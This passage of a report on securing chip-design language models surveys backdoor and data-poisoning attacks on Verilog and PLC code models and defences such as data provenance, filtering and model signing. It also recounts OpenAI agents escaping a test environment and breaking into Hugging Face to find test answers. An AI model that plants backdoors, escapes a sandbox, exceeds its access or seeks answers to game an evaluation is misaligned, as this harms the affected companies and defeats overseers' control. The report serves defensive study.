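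They then varied the amount of poison in the Qwen2.5-Coder data. Poisoning 1% of the data, or about 120 samples, gave an average ASR of 45.5% across three kinds of trigger, and poisoning 10% gave 97%. The total amount of data stayed the same, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned samples from the effect of their share. Larger models, which a design house might choose for better code, also learned the backdoor better, with an average ASR of 79% at 0.5 billion parameters and 94% at 14 billion.

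When GPT-5 rewrote the prompts, it could change "security" in the trigger to "secure" or "safe". The payload still appeared in 46–51% of the VerilogEval answers. In ResBench, the rate ranged from 14% for CodeLlama to 61% for Qwen2.5-Coder. At least some of these models had linked the payload to a family of related words. That makes accidental activation more likely, so a tester has a better chance of finding a backdoor that an attacker wants to keep hidden.

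SafeTune used more realistic payloads. Rezakhani and colleagues started with 70 Trojans from recent studies and Trust-Hub, a public collection of benchmark Trojans. The Trojans were in five designs: two encryption circuits (AES and RSA), a PIC microcontroller, a serial port and a memory. The researchers used ChatGPT-5.1 to expand them into 2,500 samples. After fine-tuning on 1,000 samples, some of them clean, the two models reproduced Trojans in 76% to 100% of the tests, depending on the design.

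RTL-Breaker left out this payload, and the models could clearly learn it. But the variants used for training and testing appear to come from the same 70 originals, so the test measured how well a model reproduces Trojans much like those it was trained on. It provides little evidence about whether the model could put a new Trojan into a new design. Rezakhani and colleagues also don't explain how they decided that an output contained a Trojan.

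RTLGuard covers many more designs, but it is doubtful whether its poisoned models have a backdoor in the usual sense. Rezakhani and colleagues fine-tuned them on 8,000 samples with Trojans and 2,000 without. The paper says the Trojans activate only under rare conditions in the circuit, but it names no word or pattern in the prompt that makes the models write them. It also doesn't report how often the models write Trojans in response to ordinary requests. A second test used 100 randomly chosen requests from another dataset, and each of the four models had exactly the same ASR as in the first test. The simplest explanation is that the models usually write Trojans because most of their fine-tuning samples contained them.

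Such a model would be much easier to notice. Its Pass@1 on VerilogEval v2 also fell, from 57% to 29% for CodeV-R1 and from 42% to 18% for the larger Qwen2.5-Coder. RTL-Breaker found almost no loss with 4–5% poisoned data, and Yang and colleagues found little or none with 5%. The obvious difference is the poisoned share, but the payloads and training data also differed. The RTLGuard figures are therefore a poor guide to the kind of model a careful attacker would publish.

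None of the three papers repeats RTL-Breaker's own payloads and reports how often they appear. Together, they show that fine-tuning can teach models of this size to write unwanted hardware, with two independent groups reporting rates above 80% in most of their tests. It is still unproven that a rare trigger can reliably produce a new, well-hidden Trojan in an unfamiliar design.

### Industrial controller code

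*Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots* (An, Xiaoxia and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment involving code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps, conveyor belts and other machinery. In the attack, called STBack, the researchers fine-tuned several language models on prompts that contained a natural-sounding trigger and were paired with malicious controller code. The code followed six patterns designed for PLCs, and a three-stage automated process then made it harder to spot.

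The average attack success rate was 82.92%. The malicious code was more than 95% similar in meaning to harmless code by An and colleagues' measure, and it passed their quality checks. Existing defences did not work against the trigger.

STBack focused on the stealth of the payload, which RTL-Breaker had set aside, and the attack still worked most of the time. This makes it more plausible that a hardware-code model could also learn a well-hidden payload. The similarity figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a small malicious change can leave most of a program the same. For example, altering one condition can be enough to open a valve at the wrong moment.

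The comparison with chips is imperfect. A plant operator who discovers a bad controller program can replace it, while a chip company can't replace logic in chips it has sold. But a chip design also goes through simulation, synthesis and often formal verification, which An and colleagues' backdoors did not have to get past. They mention Siemens's Industrial Copilots as an example of commercial products that write PLC code, but their backdoors were in models they had fine-tuned themselves.

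### Predictive models in design and manufacturing tools

A backdoor in a predictive model produces a wrong prediction rather than malicious code. Researchers studied this kind of backdoor several years before RTL-Breaker, first in hotspot detection. A lithographic hotspot is a pattern in the chip layout that is likely to print badly, for example because two wires run together. Full simulation of the printing process can find hotspots but is slow, so researchers have trained image classifiers to find them faster.

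In *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD* (2020), Liu, Tan, Karri and Garg considered a malicious insider who contributes layouts to the training data. The trigger was a small extra shape. The poisoned classifier worked normally on other layouts but classified hotspots as safe when the layout contained the shape. *Bias Busters*, a follow-up from the same year, reported a defence that cut the attack success rate from 84% to about zero. The defence added modified copies of layouts to the training data and required no knowledge of which samples were poisoned or what the trigger looked like.

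A successful attack would cause defective chips or a lower yield. Engineers can still find the hotspots that the classifier missed if they simulate the whole layout before manufacture. Skipping that simulation is how the classifier saves the most time, but it also allows a backdoor to do the most harm.

Graph neural networks have a similar weakness. They treat a circuit as a network of connected parts and learn which structures are suspicious, so companies can use them to look for hardware Trojans or stolen circuit blocks. *PoisonedGNN* (Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) trained such detectors to overlook any circuit containing a particular small structure, which did not change what the circuit does. On circuits from Trust-Hub, the attack hid Trojans and stolen designs with a success rate of up to 100%.

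The more recent work that Knechtel and colleagues review is about evasion, where the attacker changes the circuit until it passes the detector, without tampering with the detector itself. TrojanGYM, a system of language-model agents, rewrote Trojans using a detector's scores as feedback, and 83% of them escaped detection. NetDeTox, which combines a language model with reinforcement learning, got past detectors of stolen designs in 90% of test cases, often making the circuits smaller as well.

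Evasion attacks are easy to confuse with backdoor attacks, but they work even when the detector's training data is clean, and the attacker needs no access to that data. Evasion is probably the more practical route for most attackers. Poisoning's one advantage is that a single structure can hide many different Trojans without new work on each.

A poisoned detector could also help a backdoor get into a language model. SafeTune uses a graph neural network to select circuits that are clean enough for training. If someone had trained that network to ignore a certain structure, poisoned files with that structure would pass the filter, and the developer would trust the data more than before. A company that filters its data with a trained detector needs to know where the detector's own training data came from.

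### Known cases

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a case in which an attacker used a backdoored model against a chip company. The August 2026 review by Knechtel and colleagues covers only laboratory work on backdoors, and RTL-Breaker is still the only attack of this kind it describes. Because it reviews research, it might not mention an incident that a company had disclosed. Semgrep also states, more broadly, that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models.

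How much this silence is worth depends on how likely an attack would be to become public. Someone would have to find the fault, trace it to the model and then publish it. Suppose the chance of all three is $d$ for each attack, and the attacks are independent. The probability of hearing nothing after $k$ attacks is

$$P(\text{no public case}) = (1-d)^k$$

If $d$ were 5%, the chance of seeing no cases would be 95% after one attack, 36% after 20 and about 5% after 60. This value of $d$ is only an illustration, since nobody has the data to estimate the real one. But for any low value of $d$, a lack of cases is decent evidence against a large number of attacks and almost no evidence against one or two.

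The value of $d$ is probably low. Engineers who find a strange condition in the RTL before tape-out will usually treat it as a bug, fix it and move on. To connect it to a backdoor, they would need to have the original prompt and the exact checkpoint, and to notice that the fault comes back only with certain wording. The slow adder doesn't even have a fault to investigate. A company that did discover a backdoor might prefer not to tell its customers.

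Chip design, manufacture and delivery can take years, and a Trojan may stay inactive for much longer before the circuit condition that triggers it occurs. Vendors launched many RTL-writing agents only in 2026, so chips designed with them have had little time to fail in the field.

The lack of cases may also be because the attack is not yet attractive. An attacker who publishes a checkpoint can't be sure that a chip company will download it, that an engineer will use the trigger, or that the payload will survive verification. Someone who can already get into a company's network might find it easier to change the RTL directly. But a download becomes more likely as more design houses use models from outside.

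## Checking training data for chip design models

A design house that trains or fine-tunes its own model can check the data before training for poisoned examples that would create a backdoor, while they are still text that a person can read. How much it finds depends on where the text came from and who could have changed it before it reached the design house.

### Where hardware-code data comes from

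Much of the public data comes from one collection. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation* (2022) describes how the VeriGen team searched a snapshot of GitHub for Verilog files, removed duplicates and very large files, and kept about 50,000. They added text from 70 textbooks, extracted from PDFs with character-recognition software. A later project, *RTL++* (2025), also used Bitbucket and the hardware-sharing site OpenCores, and preferred files with many stars, which users give to projects they like.

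In other datasets, a language model wrote both the circuit descriptions and the matching Verilog. For *RTLCoder*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for hundreds of hardware keywords, had it develop them into more than 50,000 design tasks, and had it answer each task five times. They kept about 27,000 pairs whose code passed a syntax check. For *OriGen*, Cui, Xiao and colleagues (2024) started from public code and removed the comments. They then had the commercial model Claude 3 Haiku describe each circuit and rewrite the code from that description, requiring only that the new code compile.

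These two datasets depend on public code more than their method suggests. Liu and colleagues included some VeriGen files in prompts to GPT-3.5 as inspiration for its tasks, and Cui and colleagues used VeriGen as one of their sources. A file on GitHub can therefore influence a dataset that appears to come from a commercial model.

Chip companies own the best-organised designs and, as Liu and colleagues note, almost never share them. The companies can still train models on these designs privately, as NVIDIA did for ChipNeMo.

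| Source | Who could change it | Record of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Public repositories | Anyone with an account, or an intruder in someone else's | Author, date and full history, if the dataset keeps the link to them |
| Textbooks | The author, the publisher or whoever hosts the PDF | Edition and page, which text extraction usually loses |
| Pairs written by a model | The model's provider, the people who prompt it, and the authors of any code it starts from | Model version, prompt and starting code, if the makers saved them |
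| A company's own designs | Employees, contractors and intruders | Version control and design reviews; for purchased blocks, the history starts at delivery |

Published descriptions of training data can conflict. *Towards the Imagenets of ML4EDA* (2023) says VeriGen began with 2.8 million Verilog repositories, but the original VeriGen paper gives that number as the size of the whole GitHub snapshot. The data itself is also often unavailable. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* lists closed training sets of up to 556,000 samples, and a buyer of a model trained on one of them can't run any of the checks below.

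### Fixed versions and traceable authors

The company should first save its own copy of the data and record the commit (the saved state of a repository) that each file came from. It should then compute a hash for each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. If the hashes still match on the day of training, nobody has changed the files since the review.

Checking training data matters most for datasets that developers distribute as lists of web addresses, because the content at an address can change. Carlini and colleagues (2023) calculated that an attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of two large image datasets for $60 by buying expired web domains.

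The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) warns that checksums and signatures can't reveal changes made before the source published the data. The company therefore also needs to check who wrote the files. The commit history may show that a new account uploaded forty memory modules in a week, or that a stranger added an odd condition to an old, stable design. But a patient attacker, or one with a trusted maintainer's password, leaves no such pattern. A repository's star count is weaker evidence than authorship, because people buy and sell stars. If the company later finds a bad file, it can use the history to remove everything else by the same author.

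### Duplicates and broken code

VeriGen's makers compared files by their Jaccard similarity, which is the share of their combined content that two files have in common:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of text fragments in the two files. A technique called MinHash estimates this similarity without comparing every pair of files in full.

Removing duplicates defeats an attacker who uploads the same poisoned file under many names, since only one copy remains. It doesn't stop the varied samples that GPT-3.5 wrote for RTL-Breaker. It can even help an attacker by removing the clean version of a file. If someone copies a popular memory controller with 200 distinct lines and adds two malicious ones, the two files share 200 of 202 lines. A filter that compares whole lines would score them as 99% similar, treat them as duplicates, and possibly keep the poisoned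 one. A developer who compares the files in each group before deleting any would see the two added lines.

A syntax check removes code that the tools can't read, and synthesis also removes code that can't be turned into gates. Both catch damaged or carelessly written samples, but they can miss deliberate attacks because an attacker wants the circuit to work. Mankali and colleagues, for example, made sure their payloads had no syntax errors.

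Searching for particular constructs works better against some payloads. For example, the hidden copy that Yang and colleagues used comes with an instruction to the synthesis software. A text search finds that instruction in seconds, but engineers also use it legitimately, so someone has to check each result.

### Simulating each pair

A testbench can show whether code behaves as described. In *VeriCoder*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 samples from each of the two model-written datasets and had GPT-4o-mini write tests for them. Only 24.4% of the RTLCoder samples and 53.5% of the OriGen samples passed. One OriGen circuit, which was supposed to output 1 only when all three inputs were 1, compiled but contained a feedback loop that kept the simulation from finishing.

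Yang and colleagues later filtered all of RTLCoder with tests from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and about 12,000 of the 27,000 pairs (44%) passed. Random sampling can't explain a difference this large from the earlier 24.4%. It probably comes from the tests, since a wrong test can fail a correct circuit.

Losing half the data needn't hurt the model. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on equal amounts of tested and untested data. The model trained on tested data did slightly better, solving 48.3% of the problems in the RTLLM benchmark within five attempts, compared with 44.8% for the model trained on untested data.

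These tests probably remove mostly honest errors. Whether they also catch poisoned examples depends on how many inputs they cover. The test that Wei and colleagues print for the three-input circuit covers only one of the eight possible input patterns, all ones, and checks that the output is 1, so a circuit that always outputs 1 would pass.

Random inputs are a cheap improvement. If a fault needs one particular value of $n$ bits, the probability that $N$ random values include it is

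$$P = 1 - (1 - 2^{-n})^N$$

The FIFO fault in RTL-Breaker depends on an 8-bit value, so 1,000 random values would have a 98% chance of exposing it. If the fault depended on a 32-bit value, a million random values would have a 0.02% chance. Testing more inputs wouldn't reveal RTL-Breaker's slow adder or Yang and colleagues' hidden copy, since both leave the outputs correct.

Automatic repair can also hide a Trojan. When a circuit failed its test, Wei and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini change the circuit, the test or both, for up to five attempts in total. If a test exposed a Trojan, the model could change the test to expect the Trojan's output, and the circuit would then pass. A developer checking for poisoned data should set the failures aside and have an engineer read a sample of them.

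### Rare words and the code around them

Mankali and colleagues chose their triggers by counting rare words in the VeriGen collection, and a defender can run the same count. Rarity alone is weak evidence of an attack, since a large codebase contains thousands of harmless unusual names. A rare word is more suspicious when it keeps appearing with the same unusual code, such as a comparison of an address with a fixed number.

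Suppose 1% of files contain that kind of comparison, and a certain word occurs in only five files, all of which contain the comparison. If the word and the comparison were unrelated, the probability of all five containing it would be $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion. A developer could test ten million such combinations and expect only 0.001 false alarms. The real number would be higher, because files by the same author share both vocabulary and coding habits.

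This search is suited to single-keyword triggers like those in RTL-Breaker. It would probably miss a trigger made of common words, and it can't detect a payload that is ordinary code, such as the slow adder.

Removing all comments removes every trigger in them, including those nobody would recognise. When Mankali and colleagues tried this, Pass@1 worsened by a factor of 1.62, which would lower a score of 40% to about 25%. Comments apparently help a model learn how plain language relates to code. Removing them also leaves triggers in prompts, module names and signal names in place.

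OriGen's method might avoid that loss, because Claude writes a new description after the comments are removed. If the code contains a malicious condition, Claude may mention it, and the model then learns to include the condition only on request. If Claude leaves it out, the rewritten circuit will probably lack it too. Cui and colleagues used the method to improve code quality and did not test it on poisoned files.

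SafeTune is designed to automate the search. Rezakhani and colleagues trained a classifier to score prompts for risk, using labels based on suspicious words, numbers and phrasing. SafeTune uses these scores to pick the safest of several paraphrases of each prompt. A graph neural network then analyzes how signals in each circuit depend on each other and rejects circuits that resemble known Trojans.

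The filter only slightly reduced the attack success rate (ASR), from 94% to 91% for Qwen2.5-Coder and from 96% to 94% for CodeLlama, even though it had apparently been trained on variants of the same Trojans. Rezakhani and colleagues don't report how many poisoned samples got through. A small number may have been enough for the attack to work, as 250 documents were in the pretraining experiments.

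Knechtel and colleagues credit SafeTune with reducing the attack success rate to 33%, but that result also depends on a second defence that rewrites each user's prompt. Rewriting prompts without filtering the data reduced the same model's rate to 37%.

### Outliers inside a model

Poisoned samples that look normal as text may still stand out in the numbers a model computes from them. Tran, Li and Madry (2018) used this idea in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They trained an image classifier on the suspect data and recorded its internal representation $h_i$ of each image, which is a long list of numbers. For each class of images, they found the direction $v$ in which the representations varied most and gave each image the score

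$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average representation. The classifier has learned to react strongly to the trigger, so poisoned images tend to lie far from the average in that direction. The researchers removed the images with the highest scores and trained again, which nearly eliminated the backdoor in most of their tests.

The method has done worse on code. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster and colleagues found that it flagged too many clean files to be useful against their poisoned code-completion models. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) used variable names chosen to suit each program as triggers. About 85% of these triggers escaped detection, compared with less than 12% of the fixed triggers from earlier work.

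The method would also be harder to apply to Verilog, because a dataset of circuits has no small set of classes within which to compare files, and its largest differences may only separate memories from adders. A handful of poisoned files among 50,000 would have little influence on the main direction of variation. The method takes little enough computation to try on a fine-tuning set, but a clean result would be weak evidence that the set contains no poisoned files.

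### When another model wrote the data

A model that generates training data can pass on faults that are visible in the samples, as with the OriGen circuit that never finished simulating. If the model has a backdoor, it may also insert Trojans into some samples, and the checks above have some chance of catching them. Experiments from 2025 showed that a model can also pass on behaviour through text unrelated to that behaviour.

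Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, and used them to fine-tune a "student", a copy of the model that the teacher was based on. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

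A teacher model passed its trait to a student model trained on computer code the teacher had written, although a stronger model had removed every sample that referred to the trait, even subtly. A teacher that had learned to give harmful answers also passed on some of that behaviour through numbers it generated.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified version of the researchers' proof explains why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount $\Delta$, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the training text respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$, and

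$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^{\top} J \Delta = \eta \, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with a different base, because its $J$ is different. The proof covers one small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

Later findings differ on how easy the effect is to stop. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it to a small number of tokens where teacher models with different traits would have produced different outputs. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly prevented the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts usually did too. But Draganov and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, adapted the effect into a poisoning attack that worked even after a different model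 had paraphrased every sample. They could also plant a backdoor triggered by a password.

The effect that Cloud and colleagues found is a small worry for the best-known Verilog datasets. GPT-3.5 wrote RTLCoder's data, and Liu and colleagues used it to train Mistral and DeepSeek models, which belong to different families. The risk is greater when a company downloads a Verilog checkpoint based on Qwen2.5-Coder, has it write thousands of examples, and fine-tunes its own copy of Qwen2.5-Coder on them. Generating the examples with a model from another family costs little and prevents this effect, but *Phantom Transfer* suggests that traits may still spread in other ways. These experiments tested preferences and attitudes, so it is unknown whether a habit of writing Trojans would spread in the same way.

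### Benchmark problems in the training data

A supplier that won't release its data may offer a high benchmark score instead. *VerilogEval* (2023) took its problems from HDLBits, a public teaching website, so they and their solutions can easily end up in a training set. In *VeriContaminated*, a study that Knechtel and colleagues review, recent commercial models showed signs of having been trained on nearly all the problems.

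One of its two tests looks at the tokens in a text to which a model assigns the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the text was probably in the model's training data. Textbook circuits are predictable anyway, so the test may overstate how much of the test material was in the training data.

A poisoned model can reproduce a memorised answer as well as a clean model can, so memorised answers are no evidence of the quality of the rest of the training data. A buyer learns more by testing the model on unpublished problems written by its own engineers. Some developers try to prevent memorisation. Liu and colleagues, for example, removed training samples that closely resembled the benchmark problems.

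### Official guidance

In January 2025, the British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. It says that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, and should therefore record at least the address each item came from and the date they collected it. They can then check their own data when someone reports an attack. The standards body ETSI turned the code into a European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026.

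In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries published *AI Data Security*, which covers hashes, signatures and records of origin. It also advises buyers to consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. This certification has limited value because it covers only known problems, so a supplier could truthfully sign it without ever checking the data.

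The Australian Signals Directorate followed with guidance in October 2025. It says prevention is often more effective than detection, and recommends using trusted sources and reviewing and filtering the data. It also suggests training several models on different parts of the data and investigating any part whose model behaves differently. A backdoored model would behave differently only on prompts that contain the trigger, so this method works better for finding data that makes a model generally worse.

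The Australian guidance also says that attackers are already poisoning AI training data, and that research from 2025 found about 25% of organisations had been victims. It doesn't identify the research or any specific case. This doesn't necessarily contradict Semgrep's statement about open-source models, because a company's private data is a different target. The 25% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the organisations counted as poisoning and how they detected it.

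None of these documents deals with hardware code specifically. The repository, commit and hash of a Verilog file are the equivalent of an address and a date. For a pair written by a model, a design house would need the exact model version, the prompt and any code the model started from. Developers have to save these details while building the dataset, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them from the finished text.

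## Model files and repositories: tampering, signatures and bills of materials

A finished model is a folder of files. The weights take up most of the space, about 14 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. The other files are a configuration file, a tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and a template that puts the user's words into the form the model expects. The publisher uploads the folder to a repository, most often Hugging Face, and other users may publish converted or compressed copies. A design house downloads the original or a copy, usually to an internal server from which its engineers load the model. Someone can change or replace the files at any of these steps, even if the training data was clean.

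### Files that run code

An attacker can use a model file to break into the computer that loads it, without changing how the model behaves. PyTorch, the most common library for training models, traditionally saves weights with pickle, Python's format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and one of those instructions can call a function that runs a system command. Loading the file runs the command, even if an engineer only wants to look at the weights. In a design house, the command could expose the company's RTL. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has blocked most such instructions by default, but older installations and other tools may still run them.

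Safetensors, a newer format, contains no instructions to execute. The first 8 bytes give the length of a header, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loader only has to copy into memory.

| Format | Contents | Risk when loading |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle (.bin, .pt, .pkl) | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Can run any command |
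| HDF5 (.h5) | Arrays of numbers, sometimes with links to other files | A link can make the program open a private file; some models in this format also contain Python code |
| GGUF | Weights, usually compressed, with the tokenizer and prompt template | The template can add hidden instructions to every prompt; some older software also let it run commands |
| Safetensors | A header and numbers | No code to run |

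A repository with safetensors weights can still contain Python code, because a model with an unusual design may need its own loading program. Hive Security explains that the standard loading command ignores this code unless the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. An engineer who follows the publisher's installation instructions may set it without reading the code.

These measures do not remove or detect a backdoor in the weights. Converting a model from pickle to safetensors copies every weight exactly, so it copies the backdoor too. A malware scanner finds nothing because the backdoor is a pattern in the numbers, which the computer multiplies just as it would for a clean model. Safetensors protects the server that runs the model but not the circuits the model generates.

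### Lookalikes, reused names and unofficial copies

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, and an attacker can imitate either. In May 2026, researchers at the security vendor HiddenLayer investigated a fake copy of OpenAI's privacy filter, a small open model. When run on Windows, a script in the repository installed software that steals information.

A correct name can also lead to the wrong files if a publisher deletes its account and somebody else registers the old name. Every script that still uses the name may then download the new owner's files. A design house can avoid this by recording the exact commit of the model it approved, as it would for a dataset, and downloading only that commit.

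Compressed copies are harder to check because rounding changes almost every weight, so comparing hashes with the original can't distinguish a faithful copy from a malicious one. Whoever made the copy could have fine-tuned the model first, or changed the prompt template in a GGUF file. The simplest answer is for the company to download the original and compress it in-house. It then doesn't have to trust a third party's copy, but it still has to test the compressed version, since a publisher can prepare weights that make the model misbehave only after rounding.

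### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Even a buyer who downloads the right commit from the right account relies on the repository to deliver the right files. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's internal systems.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped from the test environment, inferred that the test's answers might be on Hugging Face, and broke in to look for them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI identified them as its own four days later.

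The agents got in through datasets, which Hugging Face's servers process automatically after upload. They uploaded one in HDF5 format with a link that made a server return its own private files, including credentials. They then put a command into a template in another dataset's metadata, and the server ran it. Unsafe model files have the same weaknesses, but here the repository's own machines opened the files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has closed the code-execution paths.

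According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained administrator-level access to a connected cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They changed the code in one of Hugging Face's private source repositories, proposed the change for inclusion and triggered an automatic build. The change never reached a release or a production system.

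Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI reports an altered model. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face says it found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted applications), and that its container images and published packages were clean. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to the timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test. OpenAI says one of its agents stored stolen data in an existing public dataset repository, but doesn't say who owned the repository.

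These findings are reassuring, but they depend largely on logs that outsiders can't examine. A design house that recorded a model's hashes before 9 July can check whether the files have changed by comparing those hashes with the hashes of the current files. One that first downloaded the model after that date needs hashes from the publisher.

The agents were looking for test answers, but another attacker might have targeted model weights, possibly without needing to break in. One agent found 14 users' access credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Anyone with one of these credentials could replace a model in that user's account.

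OpenAI had a related problem with an internal server that kept copies of approved software. An agent made the server store an attacker's container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the substitute. A design house that keeps approved models on an internal server has the same weakness, so it should check the files again on the machine that loads them.

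On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would buy the model repository Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reports that NVIDIA promised to keep the platform open and not to require NVIDIA hardware. Fortune (2026) reports that NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. NVIDIA publishes its own models, so it would also own the site where competitors distribute theirs. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA would tamper with them, but anyone who can verify the files independently has less reason to care who owns the site.

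### How model signing works

A digital signature lets a buyer check files without trusting the site that delivered them. The publisher has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Only the private key can produce a signature that the public key accepts. Signing a model takes four steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
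3. It signs the manifest with the private key and saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file.
4. Before loading the model, the buyer's software checks the signature with the public key, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

For files $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and private key $sk$, the publisher computes

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(f_i), \quad M = \{(\text{name}_i, h_i)\}, \quad \sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(M)$$

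The buyer accepts the folder only if $\sigma$ is a valid signature of $M$, every recomputed hash equals $h_i$, and no file is missing or extra. A SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, so an attacker would need about $2^{256} \approx 10^{77}$ attempts to find a different file with the same hash.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, uses one signature to cover the whole manifest, so an attacker can't combine genuine weights with an altered prompt template. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that OMS works with models of any format and size, and can also cover datasets.

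Anyone who steals a publisher's private key can sign anything as the publisher. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the training system proves its own identity, or a developer's, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, so a company can detect a model that a rogue employee signed in its name, provided someone monitors the log.

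The buyer has to know whose signature to expect. OMS's verification command for Sigstore takes the expected signer's identity as an input, and IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to look for a particular IBM email address. A tool that checked only whether the signature was valid would also accept a model that an attacker had signed under their own name.

### A signature that fails and one that passes

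Suppose a publisher signs a manifest of hashes for a Verilog model's four weight files, and an intruder at the repository later replaces the third file with a backdoored version. The intruder has changed only 0.02% of the weights, and the file has the same name and size. The design house hashes the files, finds that the third hash differs from the one in the manifest, and rejects the model.

The intruder could write a new manifest, but couldn't sign it as the publisher. They could delete the signature, so the company's software has to refuse unsigned models. They could also put back an older, validly signed release that has a known flaw. A signature doesn't show that a model is the latest version, so the company needs to record which version it approved.

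In the second case, an honest university group fine-tunes Qwen2.5-Coder on 12,000 public Verilog samples, 120 of which come from an attacker. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, that was enough to plant a backdoor. The group doesn't notice the backdoor, and it hashes and signs the finished files. When the design house checks the download, every hash matches and the signature is valid and comes from the right signer, because the backdoor was already in the files when the group signed them.

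Ordinary software has the same problem. In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into updates for SolarWinds's network software before the company signed them, so customers received the code with a valid signature.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has gone furthest among the publishers discussed here. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company signs every model in its NGC catalog with OMS. Its deployment software automatically checks downloads against checksums, but users have to run the signature check separately. A checksum from the same server as the file can reveal a damaged download, but not tampering by an intruder who replaces both. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change.

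Google tried a different approach on Kaggle, its site for sharing data and models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account identity. Publishers don't have to learn anything new, and a buyer can tell Meta's account from an impostor's. But if someone uploads a model with stolen credentials, like those that OpenAI's agents found, the site would probably sign it in the owner's name. Signing at the end of training, as Sigstore recommends, avoids this because the thief would also need access to the training system.

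Kaggle's prototype also checks signatures itself and shows the result on the model's page. A buyer who relies on this still has to trust the site, because an intruder who controlled the site could fake the result. A design house can instead run the check on its own server with one command.

OpenSSF's case study lists NGC and Kaggle as sites that have integrated OMS, but not Hugging Face. A publisher can still sign a model on Hugging Face, because the signature is a file in the model's folder. If the publisher of a specialised Verilog checkpoint hasn't signed it, the design house can ask for the hashes over another channel, such as email. It can at least save the hashes of its first download to detect later changes, though not earlier ones.

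### Bills of materials and build records

A signature identifies the publisher but says nothing about how the model was made. For that, a publisher can supply a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components. Two formats cover AI:

- CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has had an entry type for machine-learning models since version 1.5 in 2023. The entry can give the model's architecture, datasets, test results and known limits, and a separate field lists the models it descends from.
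- SPDX 3, which the Linux Foundation published in 2024, describes models and datasets as separate items and connects them with relationships such as "trained on" and "tested on". Two models trained on the same dataset can therefore point to one shared description.

Both formats can include hashes. A useful bill of materials for a Verilog checkpoint would list the hash of the base model, the commit of each dataset, and the name and version of any model that generated training samples. If somebody later discovers poisoned files in the RTLCoder dataset, a design house with such bills can identify every model trained on it within minutes, instead of having to read papers and write to publishers.

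A build record describes the training run that produced a model. SLSA, a framework for software supply chains, defines a record that lists the build system, its inputs and the hash of the result. At SLSA's higher levels, the build system signs the record, and the people who start a job can't edit it. If somebody replaced the weights between training and upload, the published file would no longer match the hash in the record.

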